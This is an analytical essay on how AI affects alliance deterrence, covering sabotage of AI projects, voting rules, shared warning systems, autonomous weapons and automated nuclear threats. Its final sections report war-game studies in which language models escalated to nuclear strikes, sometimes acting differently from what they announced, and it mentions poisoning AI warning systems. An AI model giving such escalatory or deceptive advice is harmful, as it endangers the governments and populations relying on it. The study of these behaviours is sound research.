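Some strategists want to use the vulnerability of AI infrastructure to keep the peace. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter each other from building superintelligent AI by threatening to sabotage any project that seems about to give one state overwhelming power. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

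A state might begin by launching covert cyberattacks or corrupting a model, then escalate to destroying data centres or disrupting the supply of chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a situation like this may arise by default. It would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and sabotage it.

Critics doubt both conditions. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that the arrangement lacks what made nuclear deterrence effective, including clear limits, good visibility and reliable attribution. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find each other's progress hard to observe. An improvement in software inside a data centre may leave no outward sign, unlike a missile test, which is easy to detect from abroad.

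The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that favours halting the development of superintelligence, published *Refining MAIM* in 2025. The paper points out that models improve gradually and in many skills at once, so a state could approach a forbidden capability without ever obviously crossing the line. A threat of sabotage might force a rival to accept inspections, but the state making the threat would need inspections to know when to carry it out.

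MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to an earlier one after an attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant, probably reached only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. In tabletop exercises that MIRI cites, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, slowing them without stopping them. A state that wanted more than a delay would have to threaten other assets, which would move it from denial to punishment and closer to war.

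Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND also object that a state that gives up its project loses almost as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose success would be worth 10 to the state, and it would lose only the 2 it had spent on the project if sabotaged. Under the attack condition, sabotage would deter the project only if its chance of success were at least 10/12, or 83 percent. If superintelligence were worth 100, the threshold would be 98 percent. A state that expected a rival to dominate it if it held back would be even harder to deter.

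Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard. MAIM is a threat to stop a project before it succeeds, so it doesn't depend on retaliation. Sabotage can discourage a developer even if the developer never learns who was responsible. They offer one fairly clear limit, which is many AI systems developing their successors without human involvement. They cite projections that this process would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to interfere. Even if a state went ahead, it would have to spend money protecting its project, and the threat might steer it toward safer methods.

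The point about attribution is correct when a saboteur only wants to stop a project, since that can be done anonymously. But the proposal also relies on small acts of sabotage as warnings, and a warning is of little use if the recipient blames someone else or a technical fault. An anonymous attack could also lead the victim to retaliate against the wrong country.

Hendrycks and Khoja's stronger answer to the charge that MAIM is dangerous is that the danger comes from the race itself, because states would consider sabotage or preventive war with or without an agreed framework. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, share the concern about preventive war, especially if the leading state can't credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. They prefer international cooperation, perhaps supported by carefully designed deterrence. They disagree with Hendrycks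 and Khoja mainly about whether announcing the threat of attack would make states more cautious, and less about whether states might attack AI projects.

Most of this debate is about two rivals, and MIRI sets aside deterrence by third parties, but other states would still have a stake in the outcome. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies to be alarmed by a project that might escape human control, and suggest that a state with a weak AI programme might prefer war to being left behind. An ally hosting part of such a project would need to know whether its defence treaty covered sabotage of the data centre. Coverage is currently decided case by case, so the ally could not be sure, particularly if its guarantor also wanted the project stopped.

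## How an alliance decides when fighting outpaces consultation

An alliance that judges attacks case by case needs time to confer, and an attacker may not leave it any. In September 2025, three Russian fighter jets spent twelve minutes in Estonian airspace. Estonia invoked Article 4 of NATO's founding treaty, which lets any member that feels threatened call for consultations. Airforce Technology reported that the North Atlantic Council, where all 32 members have a seat, would meet on 23 September, four days after the incursion. The council also met after the event in August 2026, over airspace violations in Poland and Romania (NATO, 2026).

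The wait did no harm in Estonia because nobody had fired and the jets had gone. If armed drones had been heading for a power station instead, the allies would have had minutes to agree, and if they failed, whoever was closest would have had to decide.

### Votes and false alarms

Aambø, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, uses the attack condition to study how many members of an alliance should have to agree before it retaliates. In the model, each member votes for or against, and the alliance retaliates if the votes in favour reach a fixed number.

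Let p be the probability that a member votes to respond when the attack is real. It is below 1 because a government may misread the evidence or not want to fight. Let q be the probability that a member votes to respond to a false alarm, such as an accident or an attack by somebody else. Together, p, q and the number of votes required determine R, the chance that the alliance responds to a real attack, and F, the chance that it punishes a state that did not attack.

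If one vote is enough, an attacker can be nearly certain of a response, but a single mistaken government can start a war. An alliance that requires every member to agree will almost never respond by mistake, but one hesitant government can block its response to a real attack. Aambø compares rules by Youden's J, the probability of responding to a real attack (R) minus the probability of responding to a false one (F). J is 1 for an alliance that always answers real attacks and never false ones, and 0 for one that can't tell them apart.

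Suppose four equal members judge independently, with p = 0.8 and q = 0.1. If one vote suffices, the alliance fails to respond only when all four members vote against, so R is 1 − 0.2⁴ = 0.998 and F is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344. If three votes are needed, R is the chance of exactly three votes plus the chance of four, or 0.4096 + 0.4096 = 0.819. The right half of the table repeats the calculation with worse information, p = 0.6 and q = 0.3.

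| Votes needed | R (p = 0.8) | F (q = 0.1) | J | R (p = 0.6) | F (q = 0.3) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.65 | 0.974 | 0.760 | 0.21 |
| Two | 0.973 | 0.052 | 0.92 | 0.821 | 0.348 | 0.47 |
| Three | 0.819 | 0.004 | 0.82 | 0.475 | 0.084 | 0.39 |
| Four | 0.410 | 0.0001 | 0.41 | 0.130 | 0.008 | 0.12 |

If the attacker's gain B equals its loss C, the deterrence threshold is 0.50. With good information, every voting rule except unanimity exceeds that threshold. Requiring two votes gives the highest J, but J weights missed attacks and mistaken retaliation equally. An alliance with nuclear weapons might reasonably prefer to require three votes, which lowers R by about 15 percentage points but cuts mistaken retaliation from about one false alarm in 19 to one in 270.

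With the worse information, requiring three votes gives an R of 0.475, just under the threshold, so the attacker goes ahead. The alliance can restore deterrence by requiring only two votes, but would then retaliate after about a third of false alarms. Poor evidence therefore pushes an alliance to loosen its voting rule when it has the most reason to keep it strict.

### The results for four members

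Aambø tested seven ways of weighting four members' votes across 14 combinations of p and q, measuring the chance that a real attack would produce a higher vote total than a false alarm. Equal votes did best, with an average chance of 0.932, and control by a single member did worst, with 0.719. Giving more weight to members with better technology did almost as well as equal votes. Favouring the members closest to the attacker worked best when they also had the best information, but equal votes were safer when nobody could be sure of that.

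Requiring two votes out of four usually worked best. That rule gave an average R of about 0.92 and an average F of about 0.12, excluding one case in which the members could barely do better than guess. An attacker facing such an alliance would need to expect a gain more than 11.5 times its possible loss. Aambø calls the two-vote rule the majority rule, although the paper defines a majority as more than half, or three votes. The difference matters because requiring a third vote made the threat too weak in the example with poor information.

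The figures for p and q are invented, and Aambø presents the results as illustrative patterns. The model also assumes that governments vote honestly and judge independently. Both assumptions are generous, because allies share intelligence and pressure each other.

NATO shows how much the second assumption matters. It works by consensus, and if each of its 32 members had an independent 80 percent chance of voting to respond, all of them would agree less than once in a thousand attacks. Each member's chance would need to be about 98 percent for the alliance to have an even chance of acting. NATO does reach decisions, because its governments argue and bargain until the reluctant ones give way. The model leaves this process out, and a fast attack leaves little time for it.

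### When every ally relies on the same warning system

Suppose all four governments rely on one AI system to judge whether an attack is real, and each votes as the system indicates. They then all vote the same way, so R equals p and F equals q whether the rule requires one vote or four. With the better information, R is 0.8 and F is 0.1.

Unanimity changes the most. Its F rises a thousandfold, from 0.0001 to 0.1, while its R rises from 0.41 to 0.80. The alliance looks more credible but has lost the protection that unanimity was supposed to provide. An alliance in which one member decides alone has the same figures, and that arrangement did worst in Aambø's tests.

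Mistaken retaliation also raises the R needed for deterrence, from 0.50 to (1 + F)/2 when B equals C. With the worse information, a shared system has an R of 0.6 and an F of 0.3. Its R is above 0.50 but below the corrected threshold of 0.65, so it would not deter the attack. Four independent governments with a two-vote rule still would, because their R is 0.821 and their corrected threshold is 0.674.

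Partial dependence also raises F. If the governments all follow the shared system a fifth of the time and otherwise judge separately, the three-vote rule has an F of 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.0037, or about 0.023. That is six times the figure for separate judgement. R barely changes, so an alliance that worried only about its credibility would miss the problem.

Real governments would not follow a machine so automatically, and two allies can believe the same warning but disagree about going to war. But reluctance to fight is a poor substitute for a second source of information, because it holds a government back from answering a real attack as well as a false alarm, which lowers both R and F.

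Errors can spread even if each ally runs its own software. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin-Greenberg, 2020) points out that allies may train and run their systems on data from several countries, so one country's bad data can affect all of them. A rival could insert false data (poisoning), and would look for the ally with the weakest defences. In one experiment, poisoned data led software to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Under the three-vote rule, a rival has to deceive two of four separate systems to block a response, and three to provoke a false retaliation. If the allies share a system, deceiving that one achieves either aim.

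Allies save money and exchange information more easily when they buy the same warning equipment. Koval (2026), in *The Ankara NATO Summit*, reports that eleven members chose the same aircraft, Saab's GlobalEye, to replace NATO's American-built early-warning planes. A flaw in the common equipment could mislead all of them at once, although crews and analysts can still question what they see and reach different judgements. The allies would therefore benefit from keeping some sensors of a different design and having some analysts reach a view before they see the software's assessment.

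### Entrapment at machine speed

An alliance's formal rule may also matter less than the rules programmed into its weapons. For example, two allies might be patrolling a strait. One has uncrewed boats whose software is allowed to fire on any vessel that comes within 500 metres and ignores a warning. The other requires an officer to approve each shot. At night a rival's patrol craft comes too close, and eight seconds later a boat fires, killing six of the rival's sailors. The rival can't tell whose boat it was and shoots at the nearest ship, which belongs to the second ally. That ally's ministers hear about the first shot when their own sailors are already under fire.

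In *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (Global Security Review, 2026), Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, describes this danger as entrapment at machine speed. An ally's autonomous system could open fire and, before the promised consultation can take place, draw the United States into an escalation it did not choose.

In the voting model's terms, the allies may have agreed to act only together, but one member's software was enough to trigger action. With the better information in the table, lowering the number of votes required from four to one raises F from 0.0001 to 0.344. It also raises R from 0.410 to 0.998, so a rival that understands the arrangement may keep its distance, and the boats that alarm the cautious ally may also be protecting it.

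The word "entrapment" can overstate how far an ally is compelled to fight. A promise to defend an ally against attack doesn't plainly cover an ally that fired first, and Reiter found that modern alliance treaties leave members room to stay out of a war. The cautious ally could apologize and withdraw its ships, but that becomes much harder once the rival has fired on it, and the rival may not believe that one ally knew nothing about the other's boats. Oktenli acknowledges that this has not yet become a live crisis.

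Existing procedures assume that ministers have time to talk. In December 2024 the United States and Japan announced their first joint guidelines for extended deterrence. The guidelines strengthen the allies' procedures for consultation and communication, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Guidelines for Extended Deterrence* (2024), but the public summary does not mention autonomous weapons. Washington keeps the final decision on using nuclear weapons (*Japan, US to Communicate on Possible Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 2024), and the details of the guidelines are secret (The Japan Times, 2024). Unlike Aambø's attacker, who knows the alliance's rule, an attacker facing secret guidelines has to guess how the allies will decide and could think them slower or more divided than they are.

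Allied forces already share uncrewed systems. In February 2026, more than 200 people from Australia, Britain and the United States, the members of the AUKUS security partnership, tested about 30 autonomous systems on Australia's east coast. The tests included a live strike by an attack drone. In earlier exercises, the three navies showed they could control each other's uncrewed craft. If a British officer directs an Australian boat toward a target that an American sensor found, each country has some claim to set the rules and shares some of the blame. In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Oktenli (2026) adds that responsibility might also lie with the commander whose network settings determined when the weapon could fire. Nobody has decided in advance who would answer for such a strike.

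National rules on autonomous weapons differ in substance. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 permits them subject to testing, senior review and "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard American officials describe as deliberately flexible. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal weapons that operate entirely outside human control, though that coalition has since left office. Experts at NATO have worked with the phrase "meaningful human control", which the United States rejects. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) finds no agreement even within the American debate on what "autonomous weapons" means.

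The American rules are also changing. In June 2026, President Trump's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that a revised American targeting doctrine envisions AI starting actions while people monitor them. The Pentagon replied that a human always takes part in critical operational decisions. Because the rules are changing, allies will need to check regularly when an American machine may fire.

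Oktenli proposes that each ally publish a profile of its rules, stating what its systems may attack, when they must refer a decision to a person, and how someone can recall them. The allies would use a common procedure for stopping all their systems. Agreements like the one between Japan and the United States would gain an annex on autonomous weapons, covering how the allies would report an engagement to each other and, if necessary, reverse course. For shared systems, Oktenli would apply the strictest rule any participant had declared, record which rule the machine followed, and practise handling disagreements in exercises.

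These are one analyst's proposals, and they have drawbacks that Oktenli says little about. A shared way to stop the machines seems the easiest to defend, provided that an enemy can't use it too. Applying the strictest rule gives the most cautious ally a veto, much like the four-vote rule with its low R. If allies publish their profiles, a rival can read what it would otherwise have to learn by provoking them. Allies could exchange the profiles in secret, but that would do less to show the rival that the alliance is united. A sensible compromise might apply the strictest rule to opening fire on ships and aircraft with people aboard, and a looser one to shooting down incoming drones.

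### Why allies adopt AI unevenly

Lin-Greenberg expected allies to have different weapons, which would make the differences between their rules matter more. Some members had technology companies, money and capable defence ministries, while others were still replacing Cold War equipment. Voters may also object to autonomous weapons. In a survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 74 percent of South Koreans and 72 percent of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 percent of Americans. Engineers may refuse military work, as Google employees did when they protested against the company's part in Project Maven.

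Sharing data is another obstacle. An image classifier needs many raw pictures, but governments prefer to share finished reports that don't reveal how they obtained the information. Washington withheld intelligence from South Vietnam during the Vietnam War because it feared that communist sympathizers would pass it on. Even when allies are willing to share data, they store it in incompatible formats.

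A few members of the alliance would probably do most of the fighting. In the 1999 air war over Kosovo, many NATO members had few precision-guided weapons, and a small number of allies carried out most of the campaign. If the same happened with AI, the members with the fastest weapons would have the most influence over when the shooting started, whatever the formal voting rule.

Recent practice supports part of this forecast, as the United States is pulling further ahead of its allies in organization. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for the autonomous weapons command that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. Few allies could afford a comparable command.

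But wealth has predicted less than Lin-Greenberg expected. Turkey ranked fairly low on that article's index of AI readiness, yet it is a major exporter of armed drones. Several of the NATO members adopting counter-drone networks early are small or relatively poor states near Russia. Cheap components make adoption easier, and fear of Russian drones makes it more urgent. Allies can also buy what they can't develop. On 5 November 2026, the alliance opened a common marketplace to speed up purchases of counter-drone technology (NATO, 2026). Koval counts more than $40 billion in commitments to counter-drone capability at the July summit in Ankara, but notes that most of the joint projects agreed there are at an early stage and some won't deliver until the end of the decade. Pooled purchases may narrow the gap in defensive equipment well before they narrow the gap in data or skill.

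Lin-Greenberg also worried that allies would trust AI to different degrees. In a 2018 survey, 13 percent of Japanese, 25 percent of Americans and 43 percent of Turks said they trusted it. Public attitudes are a weak guide to what commanders will do, but if commanders' trust varies in the same way, some governments will want to act on a machine's warning while others ask for proof. The disagreement would slow the alliance down, but it would also preserve some of the independent judgement that a shared system removes, which can be useful when the warning is false.

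### Deciding before the crisis

Allies don't have to confer during an attack if they have already agreed what to do. They can authorize a commander or a pilot in advance to use force under stated conditions, which is called pre-delegation. They still consult, but months earlier and about types of attack instead of a particular one.

In 2026 NATO dropped the need for political consultations before a pilot patrolling the Baltic states shoots down a drone that enters NATO airspace, according to European Pravda's *NATO to expand Baltic air policing mission* (2026). Allied jets had policed the airspace of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania since 2004, mostly by identifying and escorting Russian aircraft. At Ankara the allies turned these patrols into an air defence mission, which began on 1 August, according to the Estonian Defence Forces' *Turkish Air Force took over the NATO Baltic air defence mission*.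 Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission* explains that authority to fire now rests with the alliance's supreme commander in Europe and passes through an operations centre in Germany to the cockpit.

In mid-September, Italian jets operating under the new arrangement shot down a probably Russian drone over central Lithuania, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO shifted Baltic air policing to air defence mission in August* (2026). The interception shows that the allies can now act without calling a meeting, though a single case is not evidence that the change deterred anything.

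Pre-delegation reduces governments' control over the context in which a shot is fired. A pilot can judge whether an aircraft looks dangerous but may not know that two presidents are about to announce a ceasefire. Großwald argues that the change also moves the risk of misidentification from national capitals to NATO's military command. Before the change, the mission had fired only twice, in May and June 2026, and The Straits Times' *NATO upgrades Baltic Air Policing mission to air defence* describes the targets as suspected stray Ukrainian drones. Destroying a friendly country's drone does little harm, but if the allies had mistaken the drones for Russian ones and struck Russia in return, they would have punished the wrong state.

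A standing rule also applies to every alarm, so small error rates add up. Suppose an alliance retaliated automatically whenever its rule called for it, and faced 20 unrelated false alarms in a year. With the better information in the table, the two-vote rule would have a 66 percent chance of producing at least one mistaken retaliation. The chance would be 7 percent under the three-vote rule and 88 percent with one shared warning system. Ministers who can pause and ask questions might catch some of these mistakes.

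Rivals can test a standing rule to learn how an alliance will respond. If jets always shoot at drones but only escort crewed aircraft, Russia can send crewed aircraft when it wants to intrude safely. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, has defended that distinction, saying that allies should be sure an aircraft poses a threat before using force and should otherwise guide it out (Tidey, 2025, *What are NATO's national caveats and why do they hinder rapid response?*). The predictability is worth accepting because mistakenly shooting down a crewed jet would be much harder to undo.

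Advance agreement is also incomplete, because governments attach national limits, called caveats, to the forces they lend. Tidey explains that one country may let its pilots fire based on a radar reading while another requires them to see the target first. NATO leaders discussed reducing caveats in 2006, during the war in Afghanistan, with little result. Rafael Loss of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Tidey that governments guard these limits because the decision concerns their citizens killing or dying for NATO. Caveats can still apply to the new Baltic mission, so the response to a drone could depend on which country's jet reaches it.

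A country can instead act alone. Defense One (2025) reported that Poland would shoot down drones with or without NATO's permission. Acting alone makes a response to an intrusion more likely, but Loss warns that it may cause a rift with allies who disagree with the shootdown.

Rules agreed in peacetime can also go out of date. In March 2026 NATO's supreme commander, General Alexus Grynkewich, said the alliance was rewriting its standing air and missile defence plan for the first time in decades, according to Joint Base San Antonio. Drones and their software change much more often. An alliance that delegates decisions has to revisit its instructions regularly, or its pilots and machines will apply them to weapons the negotiators never considered.

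Pre-delegation is easiest to justify when a mistake would destroy only an inexpensive machine but a delay could kill people. Shooting down an unidentified drone in allied airspace usually meets those conditions. Bombing its launch site does not, and governments have less need to decide on that within minutes, because retaliation days later can still impose the loss the attacker feared. An attack that could seize territory before the council meets is an exception, so allies need to agree beforehand which forces may resist it and how far they may go.

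## Automated threats and AI advisers

A pilot whom NATO has authorized to fire can still decide not to. A guarantor could remove that choice by building a system that retaliates automatically when its sensors detect an attack on the ally. This would address the main weakness of a promise to defend another country, which is that the guarantor may change its mind when the attack comes. AI may also affect how the government being deterred responds to the threat, if that government relies on AI for advice.

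### Automation as a commitment

Thomas Schelling compared nuclear crises to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, only the other can swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to automated nuclear weapons. A president may decide at the last moment that retaliation would be suicidal, but a computer follows its program regardless of the consequences, unless someone has programmed it to consider them. Public pledges, high alert levels and delegation to officers are weaker commitments because a person still has to decide to launch.

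In the earlier example, the border province is worth 10 to an attacker that would lose 40 in a war, so a 20 percent chance of a response is enough to deter it. If the attacker thinks a human leader would respond only 15 percent of the time, it attacks. The guarantor then announces a machine that would respond to 90 percent of invasions. Even if the attacker thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the machine exists and is switched on, the chance of a response, R, rises to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.225, which is enough to deter the attack.

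An automated threat won't deter an attacker that expects someone to switch the system off. A satellite can photograph a missile but not the setting that determines whether a person must approve its launch. Horowitz argues more generally that outsiders can't directly observe how autonomous a system is. A guarantor could show the attacker the system's code, but this would help the attacker deceive the sensors.

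The nearest precedent for an automated threat is a Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once someone turned it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to lower-ranking officers. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it, but in the usual account a person still had to launch the missiles.

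Perimeter also addressed a different problem from the guarantor's. Soviet leaders would presumably have wanted to retaliate for a nuclear attack on their own country, but might not have survived to order it. A guarantor's leaders will probably survive an attack on their ally, but may not want to fight. The attacker knows that if they don't, they have good reason to look for a way to switch off an automated response.

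### Threats aimed at the guarantor

Schwartz and Horowitz tested a different use of automation, in which the attacker threatens the guarantor. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, and Britain and other NATO members have to decide whether to use missiles and strike aircraft against the invaders. Every respondent first read that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO against this without mentioning nuclear weapons. In the later versions, Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. Depending on the version, either Putin would make the final decision or Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. Respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on, which removed the doubt a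 real adversary would have.

The researchers surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of Parliament (MPs) that October. Each member of the public read one of the two nuclear threats, while the MPs read both in random order. After the first survey, the researchers deleted a sentence stressing that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, because they thought it might have exaggerated the effect.

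In the first survey, 35 percent of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the vague warning. An explicit threat raised that share to 56 percent and reduced support for using missiles and aircraft from 54 to 45 percent. The table shows what automation added to an explicit threat.

| Effect of automation | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
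| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | About 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower (20 percent strongly opposed defying it, against 11 percent) | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a nuclear launch by mistake | About 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

Automation made the MPs less willing to defy Russia, even though it raised their average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by only about half a percentage point, to 39 percent. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when nobody could bargain with the machine, or may have thought that such an unusual threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Each MP also saw both versions, which may have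 encouraged some to answer them differently, though the researchers cite evidence that this problem is usually small.

An effect of this size could matter to an attacker. If the chance that NATO intervenes fell by 9 points, from 25 to 16 percent, it would be below the 20 percent needed to deter the attack in the earlier example. But opinion in Parliament doesn't translate directly into R. The MPs' average opposition to defying Russia rose only from 2.5 after the vague warning to 3.0 after the automated threat, on a seven-point scale. About 70 percent of that increase came from making the threat explicit, which doesn't require automation.

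The surveys do not show whether automation would make a guarantor's own promise more believable. The respondents were judging Putin, and they may have thought he was unusually willing to build such a system. A democratic guarantor would have to convince officials in Moscow or Beijing that it had really given up control of its nuclear weapons.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) restated the argument in August in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. They describe Dead Hand as a defensive system and warn that a government might automate its threats for offensive purposes, such as keeping NATO out of a war over Estonia or Poland. They write that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, a summary that fits the public's responses better than the MPs'.

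### False alarms and moral objections

An automated system would respond to a convincing false alarm as reliably as to a real attack. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it selected information that tended to confirm their suspicions, and its results contributed to a scare in 1983, when Moscow raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise. Modern software would have a related weakness, because there have been almost no real nuclear attacks and engineers would have to train it largely on simulated ones.

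A third state or an armed group might also trigger the system on purpose, feeding it false data to start a war between two of its enemies. Keeping the system's computers off the internet would not be enough to protect them, as the Stuxnet attack on Iran's enrichment plant showed.

A guarantor might refuse to automate its threat even if the threat worked very well, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the guarantor counts the loss of its ally as 10 and a nuclear war as 1,000. Without automation, there is a 30 percent chance of an attack and the guarantor stays out, so its expected loss is 3. With automation, the chance of an attack falls to 1 percent, but there is a 0.1 percent chance of a launch by mistake. Either would lead to nuclear war, so the expected loss is 0.011 × 1,000, or 11. Automation would reduce the guarantor's expected loss only if the two chances together came to less than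 0.3 percent.

The limit is much looser for conventional weapons. If the automatic response would start a war with a loss of 50 for the guarantor, the two chances could add up to as much as 6 percent. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that their results may have implications for conventional threats, which they did not test. An automatic system that only shoots down incoming drones does even less harm when it errs, but it deters mainly by denial and gives little evidence of whether the guarantor would fight a larger war.

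Automated threats can also provoke the country they are meant to frighten. In the first survey, explicit nuclear threats, whether automated or not, increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automation made no significant difference to this reaction, perhaps because an explicit nuclear threat was already so alarming.

The moral objection applies even if the machine never makes a mistake. Once the attacker has struck the ally, the threat has failed, and killing people in the attacker's cities may no longer protect anyone. A leader could consider this, or notice that the attacker had begun to withdraw. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, whom Schwartz and Horowitz quote, see benefits from AI in many parts of nuclear deterrence but insist that accountable humans make the moral judgement about using nuclear weapons.

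A defender of automation could answer that the threat saves lives if it prevents the war, and that the leaders who installed the system remain responsible for it. This reply is serious when war is otherwise likely, but much weaker if a human threat would deter almost as well, because the machine then adds a risk of killing people by mistake for little benefit. The benefit was small among the MPs, whose judgement most resembles a government's.

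### The American and Chinese statement on human control

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, then the senior arms control official on the US National Security Council, says he would not call the statement an agreement. The two governments put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting. Vaddi still counts this as a success because China rarely commits to anything on nuclear policy.

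The American position is older and broader. The Pentagon promised in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. Britain and France made similar commitments later that year. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who proposed the idea in 2021, recalls that colleagues at the Pentagon found it odd and wondered why anyone would let a computer decide.

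These commitments still allow many uses of AI. McGuire thinks it will be very useful in early warning and detection, and objects to describing the policy as a ban on AI throughout nuclear command. A president could therefore keep the final decision but base it on a machine's mistaken warning. Vaddi notes that the commitments are also hard to verify because governments keep the military uses of AI secret.

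A guarantor that keeps its word gives up any extra credibility an automated nuclear threat might bring, but the calculation above suggests that this credibility is worth little. An adversary outside the arrangement is not bound by it. Russia has made no equivalent joint statement with the United States. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) reports that Russian military and political circles appear to agree that humans should keep full control, though they still debate whether to automate parts of early warning and command.

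### AI advisers in simulated nuclear crises

If a threatened government asks an AI model what to do, how the model assesses the guarantor also matters. In 2024, researchers found that several language models tended to escalate in war games, and that models were more aggressive than human experts in one US–China scenario. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with newer models from OpenAI (GPT-5.2), Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4) and Google (Gemini 3 Flash).

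The models led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of alliance leadership, a race for minerals, a feared first strike and a threat to a government's survival. Some had deadlines.

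On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and announced an intention. They then chose their actions at the same time, and an action could differ from the announcement. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne added accidents that sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps more severe, and the opponent was not told that this was unintended.

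At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The other side de-escalated after only a quarter of 268 nuclear threats and strikes, and after only 18 percent of those that were at least tactical strikes. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The most accommodating move any model made was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions.

Payne concludes that believable threats sometimes sped up escalation. In the main example, two copies of Claude played against each other. Each had good reason to believe the other's threats, but both escalated. Payne writes that the game reached nuclear use by turn 4, and it ended on turn 7.

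Turn 4 may mark only a nuclear threat, with the first strike coming on turn 5. On turn 5, one copy wrote that both sides had crossed into nuclear signalling, and then chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes. Payne's comparison also lists GPT-5.2 as going "nuclear" on turn 6 of its game against itself, although neither side in that game went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

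More importantly, the game between two copies of GPT-5.2 is evidence to the contrary. They also found each other highly credible, but they played 40 turns without a nuclear strike. The two Geminis, which trusted each other's signals least, reached the nuclear level on turn 1. One game per model is too few to tell whether credibility made the difference. The scenarios also differed. The Claudes played a rising and a declining power, and the prompt told the declining one that backing down would bring a wave of challenges around the world. The GPT-5.2 copies played the alliance scenario.

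The games better support a narrower claim, that it matters which of a state's commitments are credible. In games without a deadline, opponents believed GPT-5.2 would do what it said, but it mostly promised restraint and then showed it. In Schelling's terms, it had a credible promise but no credible threat. Opponents took advantage, and it lost every no-deadline game against another model.

Under a deadline, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive and won three-quarters of its games. The deadline ended the game and gave victory to whoever held more territory, which made a last-minute attack attractive. This may be a warning for outside powers, which often set deadlines for a ceasefire or withdrawal, but an ultimatum that offers both sides a tolerable way out would create different incentives.

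None of Payne's scenarios included a third party that could act. In the alliance scenario, the prompt described three allies and four regional partners as watching, but no one played them, and they could not threaten, mediate or join the war. The tournament therefore offers no direct evidence on whether a guarantor could restrain a government advised by AI. Payne leaves extended deterrence and crises with several parties to future work.

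### Whether an adviser's behaviour would carry over

Payne's rules partly explain the escalation. The side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A threat to destroy cities gained less territory unless someone had already used a nuclear weapon. The rules did not include voters, bereaved families or allies who might leave. A model that escalated was often playing the game well, and the same model might give different advice if it were instructed to value a ceasefire.

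The models also made the decisions themselves, whereas an adviser has to persuade someone. A president can reject a recommendation, ask for other options or telephone the enemy. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that language models may reason about nuclear war without it. Newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested, so the specific behaviour observed may not be found in current models.

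But a human decision-maker is an uncertain safeguard. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people who monitored a system with a reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events the aid failed to flag, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and fully reliable instruments. Separately, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were especially likely to trust it too much.

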